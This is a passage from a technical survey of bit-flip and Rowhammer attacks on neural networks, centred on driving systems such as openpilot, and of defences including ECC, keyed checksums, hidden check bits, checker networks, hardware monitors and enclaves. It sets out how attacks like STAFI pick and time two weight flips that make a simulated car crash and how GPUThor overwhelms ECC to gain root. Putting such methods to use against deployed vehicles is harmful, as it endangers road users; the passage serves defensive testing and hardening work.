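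That hope has looked much weaker since November 2026, when *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack called CoarseHammer. The attacker runs an unprivileged program on the same machine as the network and knows the network's architecture, meaning the operations and the sizes of their parameter arrays, but has no weights, gradients or data. Earlier work had already shown ways to recover an architecture from a running system. *Invisible Hands* (2025) also did without the victim's weights, but it needed a public language model with the same architecture to work out which bits to flip.

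CoarseHammer exploits the few parameters that quantised networks keep at higher precision. In image classifiers, these are usually the biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums), which are often 32-bit integers. In language models, they include the normalisation weights, which rescale activations. Flipping the top bit of a 32-bit integer changes it by about two billion steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit integer, though the 32-bit steps are smaller.

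In ResNet-18, a single random bit flip in the high-precision parameters cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. The median loss from a flip in the 8-bit weights was zero. Those weights hold between 90% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in the classifiers tested, so tests that flip bits at random nearly always hit the weights, where flips do little harm.

Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in the high-precision parameters of six classifiers (five for images and one for spoken commands) and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The classifiers fell to the level of guessing within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and the language models within 64 flips in at least 81.5%. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips for every model. When the flips could land anywhere in the parameters, the language models fell to guessing within 64 flips in at most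 12.5% of runs.

Because almost any flip in these parameters is useful, the attack also works on memory with very few weak cells. In simulated memory with one weak cell per 100 million bits, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs. The 2019 search and DeepHammer never succeeded there, even though both had access to the full weights.

The attack also worked on a real Intel server whose DDR4 memory has built-in Rowhammer protection. In nine of the ten models, median accuracy ended no more than 0.3 percentage points above guessing. The exception was ResNet-50, which fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for guessing. The attack took between 24 and 32 seconds.

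CoarseHammer was not tested on a driving network or a vehicle computer. It can destroy a network's accuracy but can't choose which wrong answer the network gives. The parameters also have to be in DRAM, so an accelerator that keeps them on the chip would be out of Rowhammer's reach. Even so, keeping the weights secret now offers little protection against an attacker who only wants the network to fail. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defences against bit flips protect only the weights. Defenders should also test and protect the biases and normalisation parameters.

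### Why label accuracy is a poor measure for a vehicle

Most of the results so far count wrong labels. For steering angles, Chen and colleagues knew of no accepted definition of a harmful error and tried three thresholds. In comma.ai's steering model, 42% of the tested bits were harmful with a threshold of 5 degrees, 33% with 30 degrees and 27% with 60 degrees. (These shares are high partly because their number format gave 21 of its 32 bits to the whole-number part, so many flips caused huge errors.)

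None of these thresholds corresponds to a collision. A 60-degree error in one frame might have no effect, because the steering needs time to respond and the next frame could be correct. At motorway speed, an uncorrected 1-degree error in the car's direction of travel would move the car sideways by half a metre every second.

Correcting the error depends on feedback. As the car drifts, the camera's view changes, and the network computes its next path from the new view. A closed-loop test includes this feedback because the network's outputs steer a simulated vehicle, so errors affect its next input. A test on recorded video leaves it out because the recording stays the same whatever the network outputs.

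Feedback can make faults less dangerous than counts of wrong labels suggest. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that random fault injections into driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu rarely caused hazards, although earlier studies had found silent data corruption (SDC) rates of up to 20% in the kinds of network these systems contain. It concludes that testers should look for specific combinations of fault and traffic situation in which the fault eliminates a vehicle's safety margin.

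With well-chosen flips, feedback may instead let small errors build up. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on robot arms in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. Three chosen flips in an 8-bit network reduced a simulated robot's success rate from 88% to zero in 50 runs, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. GPUHammer obtained eight flips, more than the three needed here, but an attacker would still need flips in the right places. Networks that compute a movement through a series of small corrections took roughly 100 to 300 flips to break. A real arm running one of these networks failed all 20 attempts after 100 chosen flips, applied in software. It succeeded 14 times with the intact network and 16 times with random flips.

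### STAFI: two flipped bits in openpilot

STAFI, published in April 2026, applies the same idea to a car. Zhao and colleagues used the framework to search openpilot's network for damaging bits. They ran openpilot 0.8.9, whose driving network is called Supercombo, in the CARLA driving simulator and flipped two bits in the network's weights during each run.

STAFI first uses recorded drives to give each weight an importance score. The score is (g × w)², where w is the weight and g is the gradient of the error in the predicted path. A high score means the weight matters for the path, but it doesn't show which way a flip would send the car. STAFI therefore takes the 100 highest-scoring weights, flips their bits one at a time and measures how far the predicted path shifts. It looks for the largest forward shift for an acceleration fault and the largest sideways shift for a steering fault. It keeps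 the most effective flip and repeats the search to find the second flip.

STAFI also times its faults. It triggers an acceleration fault when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the headway time (the distance divided by the car's own speed) falls below a limit such as 2.5 seconds. It triggers a steering fault when the car is moving fast enough and is close to the lane line on the side the fault will steer it towards.

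In each run, the car starts at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle. The four scenarios are a curved lane, a slowdown to 20 mph at an intersection, a full stop for an obstacle, and another vehicle cutting in. With five types of fault and 20 repeats of each combination, there are 400 runs. Each run ends at the first accident or after 60 seconds.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues flipped two bits chosen at random from the whole network, or two bits in the weights with the highest importance scores. They also tried each method at a random time between 20 and 40 seconds into the run.

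| Bits flipped | Timing | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous moment | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| From the 20 most important weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| From the 20 most important weights | Dangerous moment | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
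| Chosen by STAFI | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen by STAFI | Dangerous moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Flips chosen and timed by STAFI caused a collision in 85.5% of runs. The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing, since bits chosen the same way but flipped at random times still caused a collision in 80.5%. This matters because a real attacker may be unable to time a flip to the second. Choosing the timing mainly made the hazard occur sooner, after 3.64 seconds on average instead of 6.50.

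Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI caused 29.56 times more hazards than the strongest baseline. This figure matches the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates, 118.25%, divided by the 4% rate for the baseline that attacked the 20 most important weights at random times. The ratio is fragile because a quarter of that 4% consists of lane departures that also happened without any fault. Some of STAFI's advantage may also come from being able to flip exponent bits, since the baselines flipped only sign bits. A fairer comparison would have let every method flip the same bit positions.

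The type of fault made a large difference. Each row below covers 80 runs with STAFI's bits and timing.

| Fault | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 60% | 32.5% | 43.75% | 0% | 4.68 s |
| Steer left | 33.75% | 85% | 12.5% | 85% | 2.17 s |
| Steer right | 15% | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 1.32 s |
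| Acceleration and steer left | 50% | 87.5% | 41.25% | 57.5% | 6.95 s |
| Acceleration and steer right | 52.5% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 3.52 s |

Steering right took the car out of its lane in every run, after an average of 1.32 seconds, or about 21 metres at 35 mph. That leaves very little time for detection and recovery.

A smaller test used openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. It covered acceleration faults in 40 runs across two scenarios. The car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 35% of runs, left its lane in 50% and had a forward collision in 27.5%. No hazards occurred without faults. The newer design is therefore still vulnerable, but 40 runs are too few for a precise rate. The 11 collisions are compatible with a true collision rate between about 15% and 44%.

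All of these results come from simulation. Zhao and colleagues changed the bits in software and did not show that Rowhammer, or any other physical method, could flip those particular bits on a car's computer. Common ECC memory would repair both flips unless they fell in the same protected block, which the search as described doesn't require. The scenarios are also few and all begin at the same speed and distance, so the collision rates can't serve as estimates for real traffic. The results do show that two wrong bits can make openpilot crash a simulated car, and that a tester who flips bits at random would probably never discover this.

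### A test protocol for a driving network

A defender of the openpilot-like system could combine these methods as follows.

1. List everything the network keeps in memory, with its number format. This includes weights, biases, normalisation parameters, quantisation step sizes, features carried over from earlier frames, and program code.
2. Flip random bits at several bit error rates, which Xiang and colleagues also use as their measure of attack strength. Use the results only for claims about accidental faults.
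3. Run a gradient-guided search with full knowledge of the weights. Score each flip by its effect on the planned path and on the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead. Repeat the search with at least five sets of sample images, and report the smallest number of flips that caused harm.
4. Flip random bits in the high-precision parameters alone, to imitate an attacker who doesn't know the weights.
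5. If there is a record of the weak cells in the target board's memory, repeat the search using only flips that those cells can produce.
6. Try the most damaging flips in a closed-loop simulator, both at random times and at dangerous moments. Run the same scenarios without faults for comparison.
7. Repeat some of the runs with the vehicle's real computer connected to the simulator. *FaultGene* (2026) describes such a setup, which uses existing tools to flip bits in CPU and GPU registers while the driving software runs.

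The number of runs depends on the collision rate the tester wants to rule out. The formula for zero failures gives these limits:

| Runs without a collision | Highest collision rate still plausible (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 11.6% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 400 | 0.9% |
| 3,700 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to the flips and situations the tester sampled. Repeating one scenario 400 times mostly measures the randomness in the simulator, so it is better to vary the speed, road layout and traffic. No number of runs can rule out a harmful flip that the search missed.

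For each run, the tester should record collisions, lane departures, the shortest headway time and the time from the flip to the first hazard. The tester should also note whether any monitor reported the fault, because a vehicle can respond only to errors that are reported. The error in the planned path is also worth recording because it shows differences between two designs even when neither has crashed often enough to compare collision rates.

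## Protecting memory and weights without an enclave

A defender can detect many flipped bits in ordinary memory, or their effect on the network, without moving computation into an enclave. The measures range from a driver setting to a second network that runs beside the first. Those that don't need a new chip are easier to add to an existing design than an enclave is. They protect mainly against an unprivileged program, the weakest of the three attackers, because an attacker with root access can bypass them.

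### What error-correcting memory does with one, two and three flips

Most ECC memory uses a SECDED code, short for single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting. A miniature version protects four data bits with four check bits. Three of the check bits sit at positions 1, 2 and 4 of the stored word, and the data bits fill positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each of these check bits covers a group of positions:

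- Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

When the memory controller writes a word, it sets each check bit so that the bit's group holds an even number of ones. The fourth check bit, at position 8, makes the number of ones in the whole word even. When the controller reads the word back, it counts the ones again.

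Suppose only bit 5 flips. Groups 1 and 4 now each have an odd number of 1s, and adding the group numbers gives the position of the error, 1 + 4 = 5. The whole word also has an odd number of 1s, as it must after a single flip. The controller flips bit 5 back, so the program receives the correct data.

Suppose bits 3 and 5 flip. Group 1 contains both, so its count of 1s stays even. Groups 2 and 4 each contain one of them, so their counts become odd, which points to an error at position 6. But a single flip would also make the count for the whole word odd, and it is still even, so the controller reports an error that it can't correct.

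Suppose three bits flip, at positions 1, 3 and 5. All three parity groups and the whole word are then odd, exactly as if only bit 7 had flipped. The controller therefore flips bit 7, which was correct, leaving four wrong bits in the word, and records a successful correction.

Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. A standard code uses eight for 64 bits of data, an overhead of 12.5%. NVIDIA does not publish its code, but Lin and colleagues infer from their experiments that its GDDR6 workstation cards store eight check bits for every 128 bits of data, an overhead of 6.25%. A SECDED code needs nine check bits for that much data. If the inference is right, the cards can't both correct every single-bit flip and detect every double-bit flip.

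ECC also slows inference, by up to 10% on an RTX A6000 in tests by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), who demonstrated GPUHammer. If the openpilot-like network slowed by 10%, its median time per frame would rise from 42 milliseconds to about 46. That would leave less than 4 milliseconds before the next frame arrives, and frames that take longer than the median might miss the deadline.

### GPUThor: enough flips to overwhelm the code

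After GPUHammer, NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on ECC, which was sound while attacks produced only a few scattered flips. On four workstation cards with ECC off, Lin and colleagues counted between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with GPUThor, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, some fall in the same protected word. In four memory banks on each card, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16 bytes.

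In a further attack on an A6000 with ECC turned on, the card reported 94 uncorrectable errors in four banks, roughly one an hour. It treated one triple bit flip as a correctable error, changed a fourth bit, and continued with the wrong data.

Both outcomes help an attacker. An uncorrectable error stops every program on these cards until someone resets the GPU, so a vehicle that depended on the card would lose its driving network. Programs on the GPU can also use the bad data for up to 10 milliseconds before they stop. That was long enough to exploit a corrupted page table and gain root access on a computer with its IOMMU off. The triple flip gave root access even with the IOMMU on. Preparing the attack took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

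According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the attack gains root on all four cards with ECC on. The paper demonstrates this only on the A6000, because the researchers couldn't enable ECC on the other three, which were in cloud machines. They found no bit flips on the cards they tried with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6. None of these memory types is LPDDR, which most driving computers use.

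ECC is still worth turning on. It repairs isolated flips, and a sudden rise in the number of corrected errors can reveal an attack in progress. But Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter largely stops counting after a few thousand corrections, so this warning isn't fully reliable. Stronger codes exist, but they use more memory and bandwidth. Newer memory can also defend against Rowhammer by tracking how often each row is opened and refreshing its neighbours before their bits flip.

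The memory controller computes fresh check bits for everything it writes, so even the strongest code can't detect a weight that an attacker with root overwrites in the normal way, or an activation that a glitched processor computes wrongly and then stores.

### Checksums over groups of weights

Software can check weights on devices whose memory has no ECC. The simplest method adds up a group of weights and compares the total with one recorded when the weights were known to be good. Any single bit flip changes the total, but two flips can cancel each other out.

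The four 8-bit weights 20, −35, 7 and 12 add up to 4. Flipping the top bit of 20 from 0 to 1 subtracts 128 and gives −108. Flipping the top bit of −35 from 1 to 0 adds 128 and gives 93. Both weights are now badly wrong, but the total is still 4.

A secret key can prevent the attacker from planning this. The key assigns each weight a plus or minus sign before the addition. Suppose it assigns plus, minus, plus, plus:

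| | Stored weights | Plain sum | Sum with the key's signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flips | 20, −35, 7, 12 | 4 | 20 + 35 + 7 + 12 = 74 |
| After the flips | −108, 93, 7, 12 | 4 | −108 − 93 + 7 + 12 = −182 |

The keyed sum changes by 256, so the check detects the attack. If the key had given the first two weights the same sign, the flips would still have cancelled. The key also creates a new weakness, since two flips in the same direction now cancel when it gives their weights different signs. But the attacker can no longer be certain that a chosen pair will cancel. Each pair of flips in one group has an even chance of going unnoticed, so ten pairs in ten separate groups would all go unnoticed only about once in a thousand attempts.

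*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) builds a defence on this idea for networks with 8-bit weights. It keeps only two bits of each keyed sum, those worth 128 and 256. The first changes whenever an odd number of top bits in the group flip, and the second catches pairs of flips whose changes add up to 256, as in the example. RADAR also forms each group from weights that lie far apart in memory, at a secret spacing, which makes it harder to place two flips in one group deliberately. When a group fails the check, RADAR sets all its weights to zero. Most weights are close to zero anyway, so losing a group does less harm than keeping one huge wrong value.

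In tests on ResNet-18, ten well-chosen bit flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%. RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten on average, and zeroing the flagged groups restored accuracy to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract reports a recovery to "above 69%", but its results table does not support that figure. With the secret spacing switched on, the checks added 1.8% to the running time of ResNet-18 and 5.3% to that of a smaller network. The advertised figure of less than 1% excludes the spacing. CRC, a standard checksum for catching transmission errors, added 9.7%. All these times come from a simulated Arm processor, so they could differ on a GPU.

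RADAR checks weights each time the processor fetches them from DRAM. A simpler design checks the whole network on a timer, so a bit flip just after one check affects every frame until the next check. STAFI's flips could steer a simulated car out of its lane in little more than a second, so a full check every ten seconds would usually come too late.

An attacker who knows how RADAR works can avoid the top bits. In one small network, flipping only the next bit down took about 30 flips to do as much damage as ten top-bit flips. Storing a third bit per group would catch those flips too. A more serious gap is that RADAR is designed to cover only the 8-bit weights, not the biases and normalisation parameters that CoarseHammer attacks. These take up far less memory, so a defender can use a much stronger check on them, such as a message authentication code, a cryptographic checksum that an attacker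 can't match without the key.

RADAR also assumes that the attacker can't reach the on-chip memory that holds the stored bits (5.6 KB for ResNet-18) or take over the operating system. It doesn't examine activations or program code.

### Hiding the repair data inside the weights

Zeroing a group of weights erases them permanently. Restoring them exactly requires check bits, which normally take extra memory. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, avoid the extra memory by storing the check bits in the network's least important bits.

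SANAI first finds the most sensitive layers by flipping bits in one layer at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. It then protects only the highest three to five bits of each weight in those layers. Its strongest code adds 88 check bits to every 48 bits of data and can repair up to 12 wrong bits in each resulting codeword. SANAI stores the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, where they hardly affect accuracy. A secret key determines how it hides the check bits and which weights share a codeword.

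Scattering the weights was essential. Rahaman and colleagues flipped 500 chosen bits in a ResNet-18 trained on small images and protected by a lighter code that repairs up to four errors per codeword. When neighbouring weights shared codewords, as many as 14 flips landed in a single codeword, 22 codewords had more errors than the code could repair, and accuracy was 10.1%, the same as with no protection. When the key scattered the weights, the same 500 flips put at most three errors in any codeword, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

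Protecting a small share of the weights may not preserve accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, SANAI protected only 10% of the weights. It repaired every protected codeword after 500 bit flips, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because of the flips in the unprotected weights. SANAI can protect at most about 48% of a network because its check bits must fit in the unprotected layers.

With random errors, most of the networks tested stayed close to their normal accuracy until 12% of the bits in the protected layers were wrong. That is more than the 6 to 7.5% that one electromagnetic pulse changed in experiments by Breier and colleagues. However, these tests left the layers carrying the hidden check bits intact, and a pulse or a Rowhammer attack could hit those layers too. When those layers also had errors at the 12% rate, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 95% to 89%, still far above the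 11% it had without protection.

SANAI's hardware checker adds 0.41% to chip area and no delay, but it only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software. Rahaman and colleagues rejected a self-repairing checker partly because, when blocks held more errors than its code could handle, it silently "corrected" 44 to 47% of them to wrong values, the same kind of failure as GPUThor's triple flip. An attacker who obtains SANAI's key can again concentrate flips in one codeword, and anyone with root can read the key if it is kept in ordinary memory.

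RADAR and SANAI target networks with integer weights, but openpilot 0.10.3 uses 16-bit floats. To use either, a carmaker would have to quantise the network or adapt the method and test it again.

### Program code needs its own check

Protecting the weights isn't enough if an attacker can change the program that uses them. Compilers can turn a neural network into a stand-alone program, and *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes attacks that flip bits in that program's instructions. The attacks needed 1.4 flips on average, compared with 12 to 24 for earlier attacks on weights. Neither RADAR nor SANAI would detect them, because the weights don't change. Moving the check into the compiled program doesn't help, because the attacker can then flip a bit in the check.

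Abumandour and colleagues cite *BitShield*, a defence for compiled networks presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Any defence should cover shared libraries such as cuBLAS, which GPUBreach altered, as well as the network's own program. It also has to check the copy of the code in memory that the processor runs, because a checksum of the file on disk would still match after an attack on memory. The checking routine should run somewhere the attacker is unlikely to reach with the same bit flips, such as a separate small processor.

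### Limits on activations

Another approach is to look for the effects of a fault rather than the fault itself. The version with the least overhead limits the range of activations. Before deployment, the developer records the smallest and largest values each layer produces on ordinary images and adds a margin of, say, 10%. During operation, if a value falls outside this range, the software either raises an alarm or clips the value to the nearest limit.

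Range checks suit floating-point networks, in which one bit flip can make a value enormous. The software must test for NaN separately, because comparing NaN with a limit always gives "false" and a simple check lets it through. Range checks are much less dependable for integers. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested range alarms on 8-bit classifiers attacked with well-chosen bit flips. The alarms caught 99% of the resulting wrong answers on one set of 100 image categories, 44% on a set of ten, and only 0.12% on German traffic signs, where nearly all the wrong answers came from activations of ordinary size.

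Range limits will also miss many sign flips, which leave a weight's size unchanged. Clipping reduces the damage in each frame but leaves the flipped weight in memory, so the software should count how often it clips and report an unusual number.

### A small network that checks a large one

DeepDyve runs a second, much smaller network on the same image and compares the two answers. It accepts the answer if they agree. Otherwise, it runs the main network again and accepts the second result, whatever it is.

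The extra computation comes from running the checker and from rerunning the main network when the checker disagrees with it even though no fault has occurred.

extra computation = (checker's computation ÷ main network's computation) + share of inputs on which they disagree

A bigger checker takes more compute to run but disagrees with the main network less often. In an example from the paper, a checker 1% of the main network's size agrees with it 80% of the time, for a total overhead of about 21%. A checker 5% of the size agrees 92% of the time, and the overhead falls to 13%. At 10% of the size, agreement rises only to 94% and the overhead goes back up to 16%.

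On German traffic signs, DeepDyve caught 99.2% of the wrong answers caused by bit flips that an attacker chose, with 2.6% more computation. Tasks with more categories are harder for a small network, so the extra computation rose to 27% with 100 categories and 37% with 200. DeepDyve caught fewer of the wrong answers caused by random flips, 76% on the ten-category task.

DeepDyve compares the main network's final output with the checker's, so it can detect a fault in a weight, an activation or an instruction. It might also detect a backdoor when the trigger appears, because the bit flips that planted the backdoor in the main network would not be in the checker. The paper did not test this.

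DeepDyve's recovery method has a serious flaw. A flipped weight stays in memory, so the second run would produce the same wrong answer and DeepDyve would accept it. Li and colleagues assume that the same fault won't occur twice in a row, because preparing a Rowhammer attack takes minutes, but the attacker doesn't need to repeat the attack. The system should reload the weights before the second run, or at least treat repeated disagreement as an alarm.

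Running a 42-millisecond driving network twice takes 84 milliseconds, well over the 50 available. A separate checker network will never predict exactly the same path as the main network, so the designer has to decide how far apart the paths may be. A wide tolerance would miss a gradual drift out of the lane, while a narrow one would set off constant false alarms. The checker should also avoid sharing code with the main network, because if both use the same damaged matrix library, both may be wrong. Li and colleagues suggest protecting the checker in an enclave, which is practical because the checker is so small.

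### Monitoring activity inside the chip

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the monitor into the accelerator. Hardware counters record statistics about each layer's activations, such as the share that are close to zero and how widely they vary. A small classifier, trained on runs of intact and damaged networks, then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. If it is abnormal, BARE-AI finds the layers whose statistics have shifted most and replaces any weight unusually far from its layer's average with that average.

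Detection depends on which part of a floating-point number the attacker changes:

| Bits flipped | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% |

The weak result for the mantissa matters least, since bit flips there do the least damage. False alarms are a bigger worry. If the monitor wrongly flagged 3% of frames from a camera running at 20 frames a second, it would raise 36 false alarms a minute. A vehicle could not brake for each one. It could wait for several alarms in a row before braking, but that would delay its response to a real fault.

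Repair worked well for some image classifiers. Twenty flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.3% to 5.2%, and BARE-AI restored it to 72.5%. Repair did much worse when an attacker flipped the signs of 100 large weights in ResNet-18, because an average value is a poor substitute for a large weight that the network relied on. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 29.3% and recovered only to 46.9%.

The full set of counters made inference about 10% slower and added less than 4% to the chip's estimated area and about 3% to its energy use. With only 20 counters, the slowdown was about 6%. Rahaman and colleagues calculated these overheads for a 28-neuron network small enough to fit on the chip, but they measured the detection rates with a combination of three machine-learning models running in software. The small network's detection rate has not been tested and may be lower.

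BARE-AI's counters and classifier are in on-chip memory and registers, which Rowhammer can't affect. Only trusted firmware can change their settings, so an ordinary program can't turn them off, but an attacker who compromises that firmware can. The design needs a new accelerator, so it is an option for a chip designer but not for someone securing an existing Jetson board.

### Spare networks for devices with deadlines

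A vehicle may have to keep driving while it repairs its weights. The traditional solution, triple modular redundancy, keeps three identical copies of the network and takes a majority vote. It is reliable, but the extra computation may force the designer to use a smaller, less accurate network to produce outputs on time.

*NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji et al., 2025) uses two networks with the same design but different weights, and stores the sum of each pair of weights. If a weight is 7 in the first network and 12 in the second, NAPER also stores 19. Before running a layer, it checks that each pair still adds up to its stored sum. If a pair doesn't, a checksum for each network shows which one is damaged. If the 7 has changed, NAPER recovers it by computing 19 − 12.

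In normal operation, NAPER averages the outputs of the two networks, which is usually more accurate than either one alone. After a fault, it uses only the healthy network and repairs the other in the time left before each deadline.

Rajagede and colleagues tested NAPER on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA board with 4 GB of LPDDR4 memory. NAPER ran about 40% faster than triple redundancy, mainly because it makes one comparison per weight instead of two. It was also 4.2 percentage points more accurate on average under the tightest deadlines. At four frames a second, it met every deadline, even when the researchers injected faults during the run. Another scheme, which kept checksums and reloaded damaged weights from disk, used less than 2% extra memory but missed some deadlines during reloading.

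NAPER uses about three times the memory of a single network, or roughly 2.3 GB for the openpilot example. Its tests used small image classifiers running at a fifth of openpilot's frame rate, and all the bit flips were random. NAPER has no key, which a deliberate attacker could exploit. In an integer network, for example, flipping the top bits of a matching pair of weights in opposite directions leaves their sum unchanged, as in the earlier checksum example. NAPER can also repair a layer only if the damage is limited to one of its three sets of numbers, and it does not check program code or activations.

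### Choosing a combination

A sensible start for the openpilot-like system is to turn on ECC and the IOMMU, then add keyed checks for every parameter and the program code, and range limits with a NaN test. A small checker network would cover some of the faults these miss, including wrong activations. Checking the arithmetic itself, for example with a secret vector, is an alternative way to detect wrong GPU results.

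Even this combination doesn't stop an attacker who controls the operating system, because they can read keys in ordinary memory and disable the alarms. The last column of the table therefore covers only the other two attackers. "Partly" means the method blocks some of that attacker's options but leaves the gaps described above.

| Method | What it detects | Does it repair? | Cost | Attackers it stops |
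|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC memory | One flip per word and most double flips; can miss three or more | Single flips only | 6.25% of memory and up to 10% more time on an A6000 | Unprivileged program: partly, as GPUThor showed. Device in hand: no, because a pulse can flip many bits per word |
| Keyed checksums (RADAR) | Mainly top-bit flips in 8-bit weights | Roughly, by zeroing the group | 1.8–5.3% more time | Unprivileged program: partly. Device in hand: only faults in stored weights |
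| Hidden check bits (SANAI) | Flips in the high bits of protected layers | Exactly, up to the code's limit | 0.41% of chip area for an alarm; repair runs in software | Unprivileged program: partly. Device in hand: only faults in stored weights |
| Checks on program code | Changed instructions | By reloading the code | Reading the code again at each check | Unprivileged program: partly, if it can't reach the check. Device in hand: not skipped instructions |
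| Range limits | Activations far outside the normal range | Clipping reduces the damage but leaves the fault | Very little | Both: partly in floating-point networks, unreliably in integer ones |
| Checker network (DeepDyve) | Wrong answers from any kind of fault | Only if the fault has gone by the second run | 2.6–37% more computation, and a second run after each disagreement | Both: partly |
| Hardware monitor (BARE-AI) | Unusual patterns of activations | Roughly, and poorly after some sign flips | About 10% more time, under 4% more area, and a new chip | Unprivileged program: partly. Device in hand: untested |
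| Two networks and their sum (NAPER) | Changed weights in either network | Yes, if only one of the three sets is damaged in a layer | About 200% more memory | Built for accidental faults. Both: partly, if they can't plan cancelling flips |

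## Running the most vulnerable layers in an enclave: AegisDNN

An enclave can protect a network even from an attacker with root access, but it makes the network much slower. Xiang and colleagues timed three networks on a desktop computer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took more than 40 times as long in an Intel SGX enclave as on the GPU. PilotNet, NVIDIA's small steering network, slowed down the least but still took 4.7 times as long. Even at that ratio, the openpilot-like network would need about 200 milliseconds per frame instead of 42, and a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds.

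AegisDNN, which Xiang and colleagues presented at a real-time systems conference in December 2021, runs some of a network's layers in the enclave and leaves the rest on the GPU, where an attacker can still corrupt them. It chooses the enclave layers so that corruption on the GPU rarely changes the network's answer and the network still finishes on time.

### Sharing the enclave

Part of the slowdown comes from swapping data in and out of the enclave's 128 MB of memory, and this gets much worse when several networks share the enclave. Xiang and colleagues ran a program that repeatedly read 30 MB of enclave memory, then started a second one that did the same with 200 MB. The first program took 3.7 times as long on average and 120 times as long in the worst case. The researchers couldn't predict when the worst case would occur, which makes it very hard to plan for a deadline.

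AegisDNN therefore uses separate locks for the enclave and the GPU, so only one network can use each device at a time. A network may have to wait, but it then has the whole enclave to itself, and any swapping it causes counts towards its own worst-case time. However, one slow layer delays every other network that needs the enclave.

### Profiling each layer

AegisDNN first estimates each layer's worst-case running time on each device from the longest run it observes. This time includes copying data in and out, and overheads such as starting the GPU program. AegisDNN loads protected weights into the enclave at start-up, so it only has to copy in the layer's input for each frame.

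AegisDNN then measures how much damage faults in each layer cause. It flips bits in one layer's weights at a chosen bit error rate (BER), leaves the other layers intact, and counts how often the network's top answer changes. It repeats this for the layer's input. The layer's output doesn't need a separate test because it is the next layer's input.

AlexNet shows why both measurements matter. Faults had almost no effect in 13 of its 22 layers, so protecting those would waste time. Two of the others illustrate the trade-off:

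| AlexNet layer | Slowdown in the enclave | SDC probability from faults in its weights |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1,184 ms | 0.09 |
| 19 | 262 ms | 0.39 |

Layer 17 needs over 200 MB, more than the enclave holds. Protecting layer 19 instead removes about 20 times as much risk per millisecond, but it still takes 262 milliseconds, which is a lot. PilotNet's last three layers ran faster in the enclave than on the GPU because they are so small that copying data to the GPU and starting its program took longer than the arithmetic.

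### Predicting the risk for any set of layers

Testing layers one at a time doesn't show what happens when faults can hit several of them at once. Each layer is either protected or not, so a network with N layers has 2^N combinations. For AlexNet that is about 4.2 million, and Xiang and colleagues estimate that testing every combination by fault injection would take 33 years.

AegisDNN tests a random sample of arrangements instead and fits a linear regression to the results:

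predicted SDC = c + Σ aⱼ · inⱼ + Σ bⱼ · wⱼ

Here c is the SDC probability with no protection. The value wⱼ is 1 if layer j runs in the enclave and 0 otherwise, and bⱼ is the change in risk from protecting that layer's weights. Similarly, inⱼ is 1 only if layers j − 1 and j are both in the enclave, and aⱼ is the further change from protecting the data passed between them. All the a's and b's are zero or negative because protection never raises the predicted risk.

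The inⱼ terms are included because running a single layer in the enclave protects its weights but not its input. The previous layer's output came from the GPU through ordinary memory, where an attacker could have changed it, so the enclave could compute correctly on corrupted data. When two neighbouring layers both run in the enclave, the data between them never leaves it, which also avoids copying that data out and back in. The network's first input is always exposed because it comes from outside.

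| Network | Arrangements tested | Time for the sample | Estimated time for all arrangements | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 128 | 0.56 hours | 2.25 hours | 4.6 percentage points |
| PilotNet | 512 | 3.75 hours | 60 hours | 2.1 points |
| AlexNet | 1,024 | 72 hours | 33 years | 1.2 points |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 28 hours | 17 years | 4.8 points |

LeNet, a character-recognition network, and PilotNet were small enough to test completely, and the formula's average errors against those full results were 4.3 and 1.0 points respectively. An average error of nearly 5 points matters when the target is 90%, because the true figure for an arrangement calculated at 90% could easily be 85%.

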